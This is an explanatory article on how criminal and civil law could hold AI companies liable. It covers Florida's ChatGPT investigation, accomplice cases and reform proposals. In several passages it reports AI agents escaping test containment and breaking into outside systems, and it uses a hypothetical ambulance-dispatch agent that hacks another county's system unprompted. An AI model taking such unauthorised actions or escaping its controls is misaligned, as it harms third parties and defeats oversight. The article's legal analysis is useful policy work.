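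On 7 August Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Meta about its disclosure, including how it authorises weaker safeguards during tests. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI and called its handling of the test "reckless", according to *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026). He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. A senator cannot prosecute anyone, and calling a company "reckless" in a letter has no legal effect.

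No prosecutor had announced charges over any of the intrusions by early December. Lying to the inquiries could still be a crime, and one easier to prove than the hacking. BP's obstruction felony was for giving Congress false information about the size of its oil spill. An OpenAI manager who knowingly gave Hawley's subcommittee a false account of the June alert would risk a similar charge, even if nobody had committed a crime in June.

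### Florida's investigation of ChatGPT

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner with murder and obtained his conversations with ChatGPT. According to Ramsden and Loring, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier alleged that Ikner had asked the chatbot about weapons and that it gave him information about when and where on campus he would find more people.

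Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged role in a shooting at Florida State University. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), bases the investigation on a Florida law under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier argued that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges. His office demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats of violence and cooperation with the police, and charts of its managers. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* reports that he acknowledged the case was "uncharted territory".

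OpenAI denied responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and had not encouraged illegal activity. She added that the company had shared information with the police on its own initiative (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*).

Uthmeier's comparison with a person leaves out intent, the hardest part of the case. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, an accomplice must have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". Suppose a student tells a friend that he plans to shoot people at the student union, then asks when it is busiest. A friend who answers "around noon" may be an accomplice. If a chatbot gives the same answer and no employee ever reads the exchange, nobody at the company knew about the plan or wanted it to succeed.

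Ramsden and Loring suggest that a developer might also be criminally liable if it consciously ignored clear risks. That describes recklessness, which is not enough for accomplice liability but might support a different charge. Florida treats killing someone by "culpable negligence" as manslaughter, which requires reckless disregard for human life. A prosecutor would also have to prove that OpenAI's conduct caused the deaths, even though a gunman deliberately chose to shoot.

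On 1 June Florida also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. It accuses them of ignoring repeated safety warnings from inside and outside the company and of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). Those allegations concern business practices, so the state can win without proving that anyone intended a killing. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to the state courts in September. On 28 September Uthmeier asked for an emergency order restricting ChatGPT in Florida, citing the agents' intrusions as well as harm to minors (Sutton, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, 2026).

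On the day he filed the civil suit, Uthmeier said the separate criminal investigation was continuing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). His office has not announced charges. He has since proposed a new statute on chatbots that take part in crimes.

### When does a service become an accomplice?

Many companies provide services that criminals use. Three well-known cases show what a company must know and intend before courts treat it as taking part in the crime.

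Backpage was a website for classified advertisements, many of them for prostitution. Its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to conspiring to facilitate prostitution. He admitted knowing that most of the escort advertisements were for prostitution, and that the company had removed words and pictures that made this obvious before publishing the advertisements. In 2023 a jury convicted two other executives of conspiracy and money laundering, and a judge later sentenced each of them to ten years. The jury convicted a co-founder, Michael Lacey, on only one count, of money laundering. The editing was strong evidence because a company trying to keep prostitution off its site would have deleted the advertisements.

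Federal prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with conspiring to distribute drugs. They alleged that FedEx had kept delivering pills for illegal online pharmacies for years after officials warned it, and that it had set up a special credit policy for these customers because they often left bills unpaid when the government shut them down. FedEx replied that it had repeatedly asked the Drug Enforcement Administration for a list of illegal pharmacies so it could stop serving them. The company faced a fine of up to $1.6 billion. In June 2016, a few days into the trial, prosecutors dropped the case, and Judge Charles Breyer called FedEx "factually innocent".

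*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) was a civil case. A gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding terrorism. The companies knew that the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not make them liable. Justice Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The platforms had treated Islamic State like any other user, their recommendation systems worked the same way for all content, and nothing tied the companies to the attack.

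| Company | What it knew | What it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpage | Most of its escort advertisements sold sex | Edited them to disguise this and published them | Convictions |
| FedEx | Some online pharmacies were illegal | Kept delivering, and asked officials which ones | Charges dropped |
| Twitter | Islamic State had accounts | Gave them the same service as everyone else | Not liable |
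| OpenAI, in Florida | Not yet public | Answered the accused gunman's questions | No charges announced |

ChatGPT's answers are more closely connected to a particular crime than Twitter's recommendations were, because ChatGPT wrote them for one user in response to his questions. That difference helps Uthmeier prove assistance but not intent. To bring a case like the one against Backpage, prosecutors would need evidence that employees knew users were planning violence with ChatGPT and changed the product to keep them as customers.

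Suppose instead that an automated filter had flagged a conversation about a shooting and an employee had read it. If the employee closed the account, there would be little to prosecute. If a manager then restored it because the user was paying $200 a month, prosecutors could argue that the company had knowingly kept helping a particular person who was planning a particular crime. They would still have to persuade a jury that the manager wanted the crime to happen, but a charge based on recklessness would be much stronger.

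Section 230, a federal law, may also hinder state prosecutors, because it protects online services from state charges over content that other people provide. In 2016 a California judge relied on it to dismiss pimping charges against Backpage's executives, which is one reason the later convictions came in federal court. OpenAI would have trouble using the same defence, because ChatGPT writes its answers itself. In the private lawsuits over the shooting, the company contends that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

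### Is building advanced AI already reckless endangerment?

Both investigations concern past events, but some critics argue that AI companies are already committing a crime by building systems that might kill everyone. A post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is often discussed, argued that prosecutors could use existing law without waiting for a catastrophe, because reckless endangerment requires no injury.

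The argument has some force because people who build these systems have warned of the danger themselves. Hawley's letter to Altman mentions three Anthropic researchers who had publicly put the chance that AI could kill all human beings within a decade above 10%. Most people would call it reckless to build a chemical plant that its own engineers thought had a 10% chance of destroying the town, however useful the chemicals were. The companies also know that they do not fully control their systems. OpenAI called the July intrusion a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were approaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control".

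A prosecutor would first have to identify the dangerous act. The researchers' estimate covers everything the industry might do in ten years, but a charge must describe something a defendant did. Suppose ten companies each train two advanced models a year, and the risk is spread evenly over the resulting 200 models. A total risk of 10% would then be 0.05% for each model, or one in 2,000. With eight billion people alive, that equals four million expected deaths per model. But no court has said whether such a low probability can support the charge, and the real risk is probably concentrated in a few models that nobody can identify in advance.

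The prosecutor would also have to explain how one company's act creates the danger. A company could reply that its rivals would build the same system a few months later if it stopped. This defence is fairly weak, because a driver in an illegal street race is reckless even if the race would have gone ahead without him. A better defence is that nobody can describe how the catastrophe would happen. Judges who followed New York's decision on the chewing-gum factory, where prosecutors could not show what had set off the dust, would probably dismiss the charge. The Massachusetts court that upheld the nightclub owner's convictions cared less about the exact trigger, but in that case everyone understood how a fire could kill people in a room with locked exits.

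The hardest part may be proving that the defendant was aware of the risk. A researcher's published estimate shows what that researcher believes, but an executive may sincerely think the risk is one in a million. If prosecutors relied on published estimates, the easiest people to convict would be the employees who had been most open about the danger, including many who work on reducing it, and their colleagues would learn not to publish estimates.

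Finally, government support makes it hard to prove that the risk is unjustifiable. Trump's June order, for example, is titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". A jury could still find that a company was reckless in making a product the government encourages.

The penalty, at most a year in jail under the Model Penal Code, would also be too light for the alleged danger. Critics mainly want the companies to stop, and a civil court can order that more directly than a criminal court can.

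A charge over a particular system is more realistic. The July intrusion probably did not endanger anyone's life, since Hugging Face hosts software. If agents that had already escaped once got out again and shut down a hospital's computers, the prosecutor could identify the act, the victims and the earlier warning.

### A test car and two dogs

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and its designers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the software was driving, and a few months earlier had reduced the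 crew from two people to one. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road, and police concluded that a television show had been playing on Vasquez's phone.

Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operation, had warned executives by email five days before the crash that the cars were often in accidents. A county prosecutor nevertheless decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

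The decision not to charge Uber is hard to defend in full. Vasquez was careless, but Uber knew that people stop paying attention when a machine drives, and it removed two safeguards against that. Arizona's homicide law would have let prosecutors charge the company. They would have had to show that Uber's decisions, and not only Vasquez's inattention, caused the death. They could have argued that the second crew member was there precisely to guard against a tired or distracted operator. The outcome is a warning to staff at AI companies, because an on-call employee who lets a test continue is in the same position as Vasquez.

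Prosecutors can win a murder conviction when one person has all the knowledge of the danger, as they did against Marjorie Knoller, the San Francisco dog owner. She knew about the earlier incidents, and a vet had written to her that the dogs would be "a liability in any household". She still took one of them, which weighed well over 100 pounds, into the hallway without a muzzle, and it killed her neighbour. After the California Supreme Court's ruling, a judge reinstated her murder conviction and sentenced her to 15 years to life.

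Prosecutors did not have to prove that Knoller wanted her dogs to kill. Because homicide law does not always require such intent, it is much easier to apply to autonomous AI than the CFAA is. If an agent's attack on a hospital killed a patient, a prosecutor could support a manslaughter charge by proving that a manager knew the agent might endanger lives, disregarded that risk and so caused the death. The prosecutor would not need to prove that anyone intended the agent to enter the hospital's computers.

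An AI company's knowledge, unlike Knoller's, is spread among many people, as OpenAI's was between May and July. The First Circuit might let a jury combine what each of them knew, as it did in the Bank of New England case, but recklessness still requires someone who understood the danger.

### The records prosecutors would look for

Alston & Bird considers an unexpected intrusion hard to prosecute, but says its view could change given facts such as ignored warnings, disabled controls and repeated signs of unauthorised behaviour. At OpenAI, the most important records would be those from late May to 8 July, including what the on-call staff wrote when they let the test continue on 27 June, and any that show who approved the restart and whether anyone had proposed running the monitors.

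| Record from before the restart | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| "We have closed the route they used. Restart, and watch the traffic." | Reasonable care, or negligence if the watching never happened |
| "They will probably find another way out, but we need the results this week." | Recklessness |
| "They are getting into other companies' servers. Let them finish." | Intentional access, and a possible CFAA felony |

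Earlier incidents could matter as much as internal messages. OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems in May and the Australian health portal in June. If the managers who restarted the tests knew about either attack, they could not say they expected the agents to affect only OpenAI's own systems. If OpenAI discovered the attacks only when it reviewed its logs after July, the late discovery would show poor monitoring but not a guilty mind.

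The disclosures also weaken any claim by other developers that they did not know about the risk. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* concludes that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". A company that tests a hacking model in 2027 without checking whether the model can reach the internet will find it much harder to call an escape unforeseeable than Anthropic would have in April 2026.

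Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, with the risk assessment, the containment measures and the names of those who approved it. Such a record protects managers who took the risk seriously, but it also identifies who approved each decision, which is information prosecutors lacked in the PG&E and BP cases. Blunt Rochester has already asked Meta in a letter how it makes these decisions. If a manager reads about an earlier escape and then signs an approval without adding any new precaution, that approval will be the prosecutors' best evidence.

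## Would new offences make AI companies more careful?

If nobody at an AI company has noticed an earlier escape, there may be no one to convict and so no crime to attribute to the company. An AI agent cannot have a guilty mind in law, and a company is usually guilty only if a human who works for it has one. In the United States that person can be an employee, while in Britain it normally has to be a senior manager. As companies hand more work to agents, fewer people will know enough about any one decision to be guilty of a crime because of it. Reformers have proposed several ways to make companies liable in such cases.

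### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge who previously worked as a lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, wants legislators to create a crime that does not depend on a guilty human. Prosecutors would have to prove that:

1. Conduct by an AI system caused harm above a threshold set in the statute.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Using it only inside the company would count as deployment.

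The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the harm.

Slabe takes section 199 of Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 as a model. It makes a large organisation guilty if an employee or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. It has to prove this only on the balance of probabilities. Slabe thinks the company should bear the burden of proof because it has the evidence.

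Slabe's offence would go further than section 199 by requiring prosecutors to prove only harm, whereas British prosecutors must still prove that a human committed fraud. A doctor who makes an honest and reasonable mistake commits no crime, even if the patient dies, but if an AI system made the same mistake, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Legislators could reduce this problem by covering only conduct that would be criminal if a person did it, but then prosecutors would again have to fit an AI's behaviour to the elements of an existing crime, which Slabe wants to avoid.

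Britain has used this design since 2010 for companies that fail to prevent bribery. In 2018 a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, an office refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, after its managing director paid bribes to win contracts. The jury rejected the firm's argument that its general rules on honesty and its payment checks were enough for a company of its size. An AI developer would find it harder to predict a jury's view, because there is much less agreement about which precautions are reasonable against a rogue agent than against bribes.

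American courts might also object to the reversed burden of proof. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let New York require a man accused of murder to prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, because the state had made this a defence and not part of the crime. Congress could write Slabe's offence the same way. But the Court said that the Constitution limits how far legislators can shift the burden, and Slabe calls his offence a negligence crime "in substance". A defendant could argue that prosecutors must therefore prove the negligence.

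Congress has already made one kind of compliance failure a crime, as Slabe points out. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. But that offence requires willfulness, so it does not cover cases where nobody at the company understood the problem.

### Treating the agent as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would keep the existing crimes but change whose acts count as a company's. As Slabe describes the proposal, courts would treat an AI system's conduct as the firm's own, as they do an employee's, if the firm controls the system and benefits from what it does. If an AI agent broke into a computer system, the break-in would count as the company's under existing hacking laws. Since the agent has no guilty mind, courts would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

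This would need less new law than Slabe's offence, and perhaps none if judges accepted the argument. But a pattern may be hard to prove, especially after a single serious incident, and investigating how thousands of agents behaved is slow and expensive. Slabe also objects that the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt. The Hilton hotel in Portland was convicted although its managers had told the purchasing agent not to take part in the scheme, and a careful AI developer could be convicted in the same way.

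It may also be unclear which company is the employer. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, an Australian asked an AI agent to get them a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed someone else from the list. One company may train the model behind such an agent, another may adapt it and a third may host it. All three might profit from the agent's work, but each would control only part of its behaviour.

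### Florida's proposal and Italy's new crime

On 8 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that the law could cover any business that owns, controls or distributes the system, including one with practical control over its training or safety settings. A convicted company could have to pay fines and compensate victims. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* adds that courts could appoint a monitor or suspend the company's activity in Florida. Legislators will not consider the plan before March unless they or the governor call a special session.

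Uthmeier's office did not publish a full text or say what a company would have to know or intend, which is the most important question. If prosecutors had to prove that managers intended to help a criminal, the law would add little to Florida's existing rules on accomplices. If they had to prove nothing about what managers knew or intended, an app store that distributed a chatbot might be guilty because of one conversation. The text would also have to define what counts as taking part in a crime. Uthmeier's investigators are examining a case in which a man accused of killing two doctoral students allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbours could hear a gunshot.

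Italy has already enacted new offences. Law 132/2025 required the government to adapt Italian law to the EU AI Act, and one of the resulting decrees added article 437-bis to the criminal code. *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), a legal news report from NT+ Diritto, says the decree took effect on 30 September 2026. It is now a crime to omit the technical safety measures or human oversight required for a high-risk AI system, if the omission endangers someone's life or safety. The sentence is one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the danger is to national security. Illegally altering a high-risk system carries up to six years, or ten in national security cases.

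Three features keep the Italian crime narrow, as Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, explains in an analysis of the draft decree:

- The system must count as high-risk under the AI Act. This category includes uses such as screening job applicants or running critical infrastructure, but not every system in those fields.
- The omission must create a concrete danger, so breaking a rule is not enough.
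- The defendant must have acted with intent or gross negligence. Gross negligence earns a sentence between a sixth and a third shorter.

Under Italy's general law on corporate liability, a court can also punish the company, even if nobody can identify the employee responsible. This partly closes the gap that worries Slabe. Prosecutors must still prove that a crime was committed, so someone must have been at least grossly negligent. The draft set the company's fine at 600 to 1,000 units. Italian judges value each unit at between €258 and €1,549, depending on the company's finances, so the maximum is about €1.5 million. Courts can also bar the company from public contracts, which may matter more to a large developer than the fine.

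Industry critics complain that prosecutors can bring charges before the AI Act's technical standards are settled. Decode39's *AI, Italy goes criminal* reports their worry that executives and compliance officers will face risks in Italy that they do not face elsewhere in the EU. Rinaldini also worries that judges might interpret gross negligence so broadly that it becomes strict liability. The requirement of concrete danger partly answers this criticism, because a company that merely misreads a standard will rarely endanger anyone. But after a death, prosecutors may easily portray a missing safeguard as gross negligence, because precautions look more obvious in hindsight.

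### One incident under each rule

Suppose a developer supplies an AI agent that dispatches a county's ambulances and is instructed to keep waiting times short. One night, without anyone telling it to, the agent breaks into the neighbouring county's dispatch system to find out where that county's ambulances are. The break-in crashes the system for three hours, and two patients die who would have survived if an ambulance had come on time.

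The outcome depends on what happened before the release:

- **Warned:** The agent had broken into other systems twice during testing. An engineer told the release manager that it could disrupt emergency services, and the manager replied "fix it in the next version" and released the agent.
- **Unread:** The same two break-ins were in the test logs, but nobody read the logs.
- **Careful:** The company and outside testers had run thousands of tests and read the logs, and they had found no break-ins.

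| Rule | Warned | Unread | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing American criminal law | Manslaughter possible for the manager and the company | Negligent homicide possible in some states, if the carelessness was extreme | No crime |
| Slabe's offence | Company guilty | Company probably guilty | Company acquitted if it proves its precautions |
| Diamantis's proposal | Company guilty of hacking | Company probably guilty of hacking | Uncertain, because one break-in is not a pattern |
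| Florida's proposal | Uncertain, but conviction likely | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Italy's article 437-bis | Manager and company probably guilty | Guilty if the failure was grossly negligent | No crime |
| Strict civil liability | Company pays | Company pays | Company pays |

Hacking charges fail under existing law in all three versions, because no human meant the agent to enter the other county's computers. In the warned version, the engineer's message is the best evidence for manslaughter. Prosecutors would have to show that the manager understood the danger to patients and that releasing the agent caused their deaths. Under Slabe's offence, they would not need the message. Assuming two deaths exceeded the threshold, they would have to prove only the deaths and who had developed and deployed the agent.

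The new offences would make the most difference in the version where nobody read the test results. Existing law gives the company some protection there because nobody knew about the break-ins. Under Slabe's offence, the company would have to explain to a jury why it ran tests and ignored the results.

The Italian offence could apply if both counties were in Italy, because the AI Act treats systems that dispatch emergency services as high-risk. It would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, which involved agents that were being tested and probably put nobody's life at risk.

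### Making companies pay for the harm

In all three versions, the patients' families would probably care more about compensation than about a conviction. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI should be treated like keeping wild animals, an activity so dangerous that the law imposes strict civil liability for the harm it causes.

Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would make the idea law for the largest disasters. It would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. It could not argue in its defence that the model acted on its own.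 If it released a model's weights, it would also be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by other people's versions. Two deaths would be far below the bill's threshold, so the ambulance company would be liable under it only if a three-hour outage counted as a significant disruption.

Strict liability is a weaker deterrent when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Weil proposes letting courts award extra damages after smaller accidents. Suppose an escape causes $5 million of damage, but the same mistake had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. A developer worth $50 billion could never pay the other $950 billion, so a court could add 1/10,000 of that sum, or $95 million, to the damages for the smaller accident. The arithmetic is sound, but the court would need a credible estimate of the probability, and experts disagree about such estimates by factors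 of a hundred or more.

The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends ordinary negligence over strict liability. One reason is that developers receive only part of the benefit of their models. Suppose a model will bring society $10 billion in benefits and cause $2 billion in harm, while earning its developer $1 billion. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose money and might not release the model, even though society would be $8 billion better off with it. Supporters of strict liability can reply that governments could subsidise useful research directly, without leaving victims to bear the losses.

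Ramakrishnan accepts that victims will struggle to prove negligence when the company holds the evidence. He would therefore let a jury decide whether the developer was careless, without requiring further proof, when a model does something very close to a serious human wrong, such as breaking into a computer. Under that rule, the families' lawsuit in the careful version of the ambulance case could reach a jury, but the company could still win by describing its tests. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that current courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers if they consider the technology useful. The Italian decree makes a smaller change that also helps victims, who can ask a judge to order access to a system's technical records. In some circumstances the court will also presume that a breach of the rules caused the harm, according to Studio Cataldi's *IA* and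 NT+ Diritto.

### Rules that apply before anyone is hurt

Every proposal so far, apart from Italy's, depends on harm that has already happened. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that lawsuits alone would not make developers careful enough, because a victim may never learn that AI was involved, cases can take years, and a company cannot pay more in damages than it has. They want regulators to set safety requirements in advance, with lawsuits as a supplement. Ramakrishnan now calls such regulation "urgently required", with government bodies or neutral experts checking how developers investigate and reduce risks.

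Much of the advantage of punishing the violation rather than the disaster comes from the higher chance of being punished. Suppose finishing a safety test would delay a release and cost a developer $5 million, and skipping it creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster. If the fine after a disaster is $1 billion, skipping the test has an expected cost of $1 million, so a developer that cares only about money will skip it. Now suppose the law requires the test and punishes anyone who skips it with a $50 million penalty. If inspectors catch one developer in five, the expected cost of skipping rises to $10 million, and the test is worth running. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, the expected cost would be only $200,000, far less than the cost of the delay.

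The first calculation is too pessimistic about some companies, because managers also care about their reputations, their freedom and the people their products might hurt. It also leaves out the cost of choosing the wrong test. If a regulator required last year's tests, companies would spend money on dangers that no longer mattered. A court hearing a lawsuit can instead judge each company by what it should have known at the time. Van der Merwe and colleagues would therefore keep both regulation and lawsuits.

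### What has deterred companies so far

Slabe expects few convictions under his offence and hopes it would change how the industry treats risk. Researchers have studied whether punishment has that effect, mostly in pollution, workplace safety and finance.

In *What Works?* (2016), Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues pooled 58 studies of corporate crime and found little consistent evidence that a new law or harsher punishment deters companies on its own. Combining several measures had the clearest effects. The researchers also saw promise in regular inspections together with education for the industry. Because the studies measured very different kinds of offence, the review is better evidence against relying on a single new crime than evidence about how much any particular crime would deter.

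The effect of inspections is hard to measure because regulators usually inspect the worst companies, which makes inspections look as if they cause violations. California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by inspecting some workplaces at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more.

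Fines can also affect companies that did not pay them. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a state fined one more mill for water pollution, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds. Almost all of the effect came from the regulator's stronger reputation, and sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

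Publicity can also make companies more careful. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) examined OSHA's practice of issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a set amount, comparing areas with penalties just above and just below that amount. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry had 73% fewer violations. OSHA would have needed about 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction.

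None of these three studies is about criminal punishment. Christian Almer and Timo Goeschl's *Environmental Crime and Punishment* (2010) examined it directly, using data from 15 German states between 1995 and 2005, and found evidence that enforcing the criminal law deterred environmental offences. One weakness is that the number of recorded offences depends partly on how hard the police look for them.

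A conviction might deter more than a civil penalty if it damaged the company's reputation, as Slabe expects, but the evidence is mixed. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) found that companies that broke environmental rules lost market value about equal to their legal penalties, with little sign of a further loss from reputation. But Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) found that companies caught misstating their accounts lost over seven times as much through reputation as through penalties. The difference seems to depend on who the victims are, since pollution usually hurts people who are not the company's customers, while false accounts hurt the investors it needs. An AI agent that hacks a stranger is closer to the pollution case, so the company's reputation would probably suffer little unless customers feared that the agent would hack them too.

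This research suggests that Slabe's offence would do much more if someone regularly checked what AI companies were doing, and the same is probably true of the Florida and Italian measures. Regulators can tell which paper mills are breaking the rules because the mills' discharges are measured every month, but California and New York rely mainly on AI developers' own reports. The leading developers are also few and racing each other, so findings about hundreds of mills or factories may not apply to them.

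### Would companies stop reporting incidents?

Much of what the public knows about rogue agents in 2026 comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic, for example, searched its own records and published the break-ins it found. If each discovery could lead to a criminal charge, a company's lawyers might advise against searching. Ramakrishnan sees the same serious flaw in civil liability, arguing that it would give developers less reason to investigate and disclose new risks, although society depends on them to find them.

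The strength of this effect depends on the offence. When a crime requires knowledge, a company can benefit from ignorance, up to the point of willful blindness. It would benefit much less under Slabe's offence, because a company that had never read its test logs would struggle to prove that it had taken reasonable precautions. But even under his offence, a developer that stayed silent after harm occurred might avoid both a trial and a lawsuit if the neighbouring county never learned why its dispatch system crashed.

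Prosecutors answer that companies can earn leniency by disclosing violations, and research on the EPA's audit policy offers some support. In *Coerced Confessions*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, or if they were promised immunity from prosecution. Leniency seems to work better when companies believe they might otherwise be caught.

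Price-fixing cases provide similar evidence. In 1993 the Justice Department strengthened its promise of immunity for the first member of a cartel to confess. Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, found that discoveries of cartels rose soon afterwards and then fell below their earlier level. Miller interprets this as evidence that the policy exposed existing cartels and discouraged new ones. An AI developer has less reason to confess than a cartel member does, because no partner in the crime is likely to confess first.

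Companies also need to trust that reporting their own offences will help them. Skansen Interiors told the police about its managing director's bribes, and prosecutors charged the company anyway, although it had stopped trading and had no money to pay a fine. The judge could only discharge it without punishment. Prosecutors wanted to send a message to other companies, but a company could conclude from the case that reporting might not help.

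Aviation regulators offer more reliable protection to people who report their own mistakes. American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA in confidence since 1976. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will normally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

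A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that promptly reported an agent's escape before anyone was hurt, while making it a crime to knowingly hide one. The protection would have to cover the employees who reported the escape, because protecting only the company would not reassure an engineer whose mistake had allowed it. The rule would also need a limit, or a company could keep reporting escapes without fixing their causes. The EPA's audit policy addresses this problem by excluding repeat violations.
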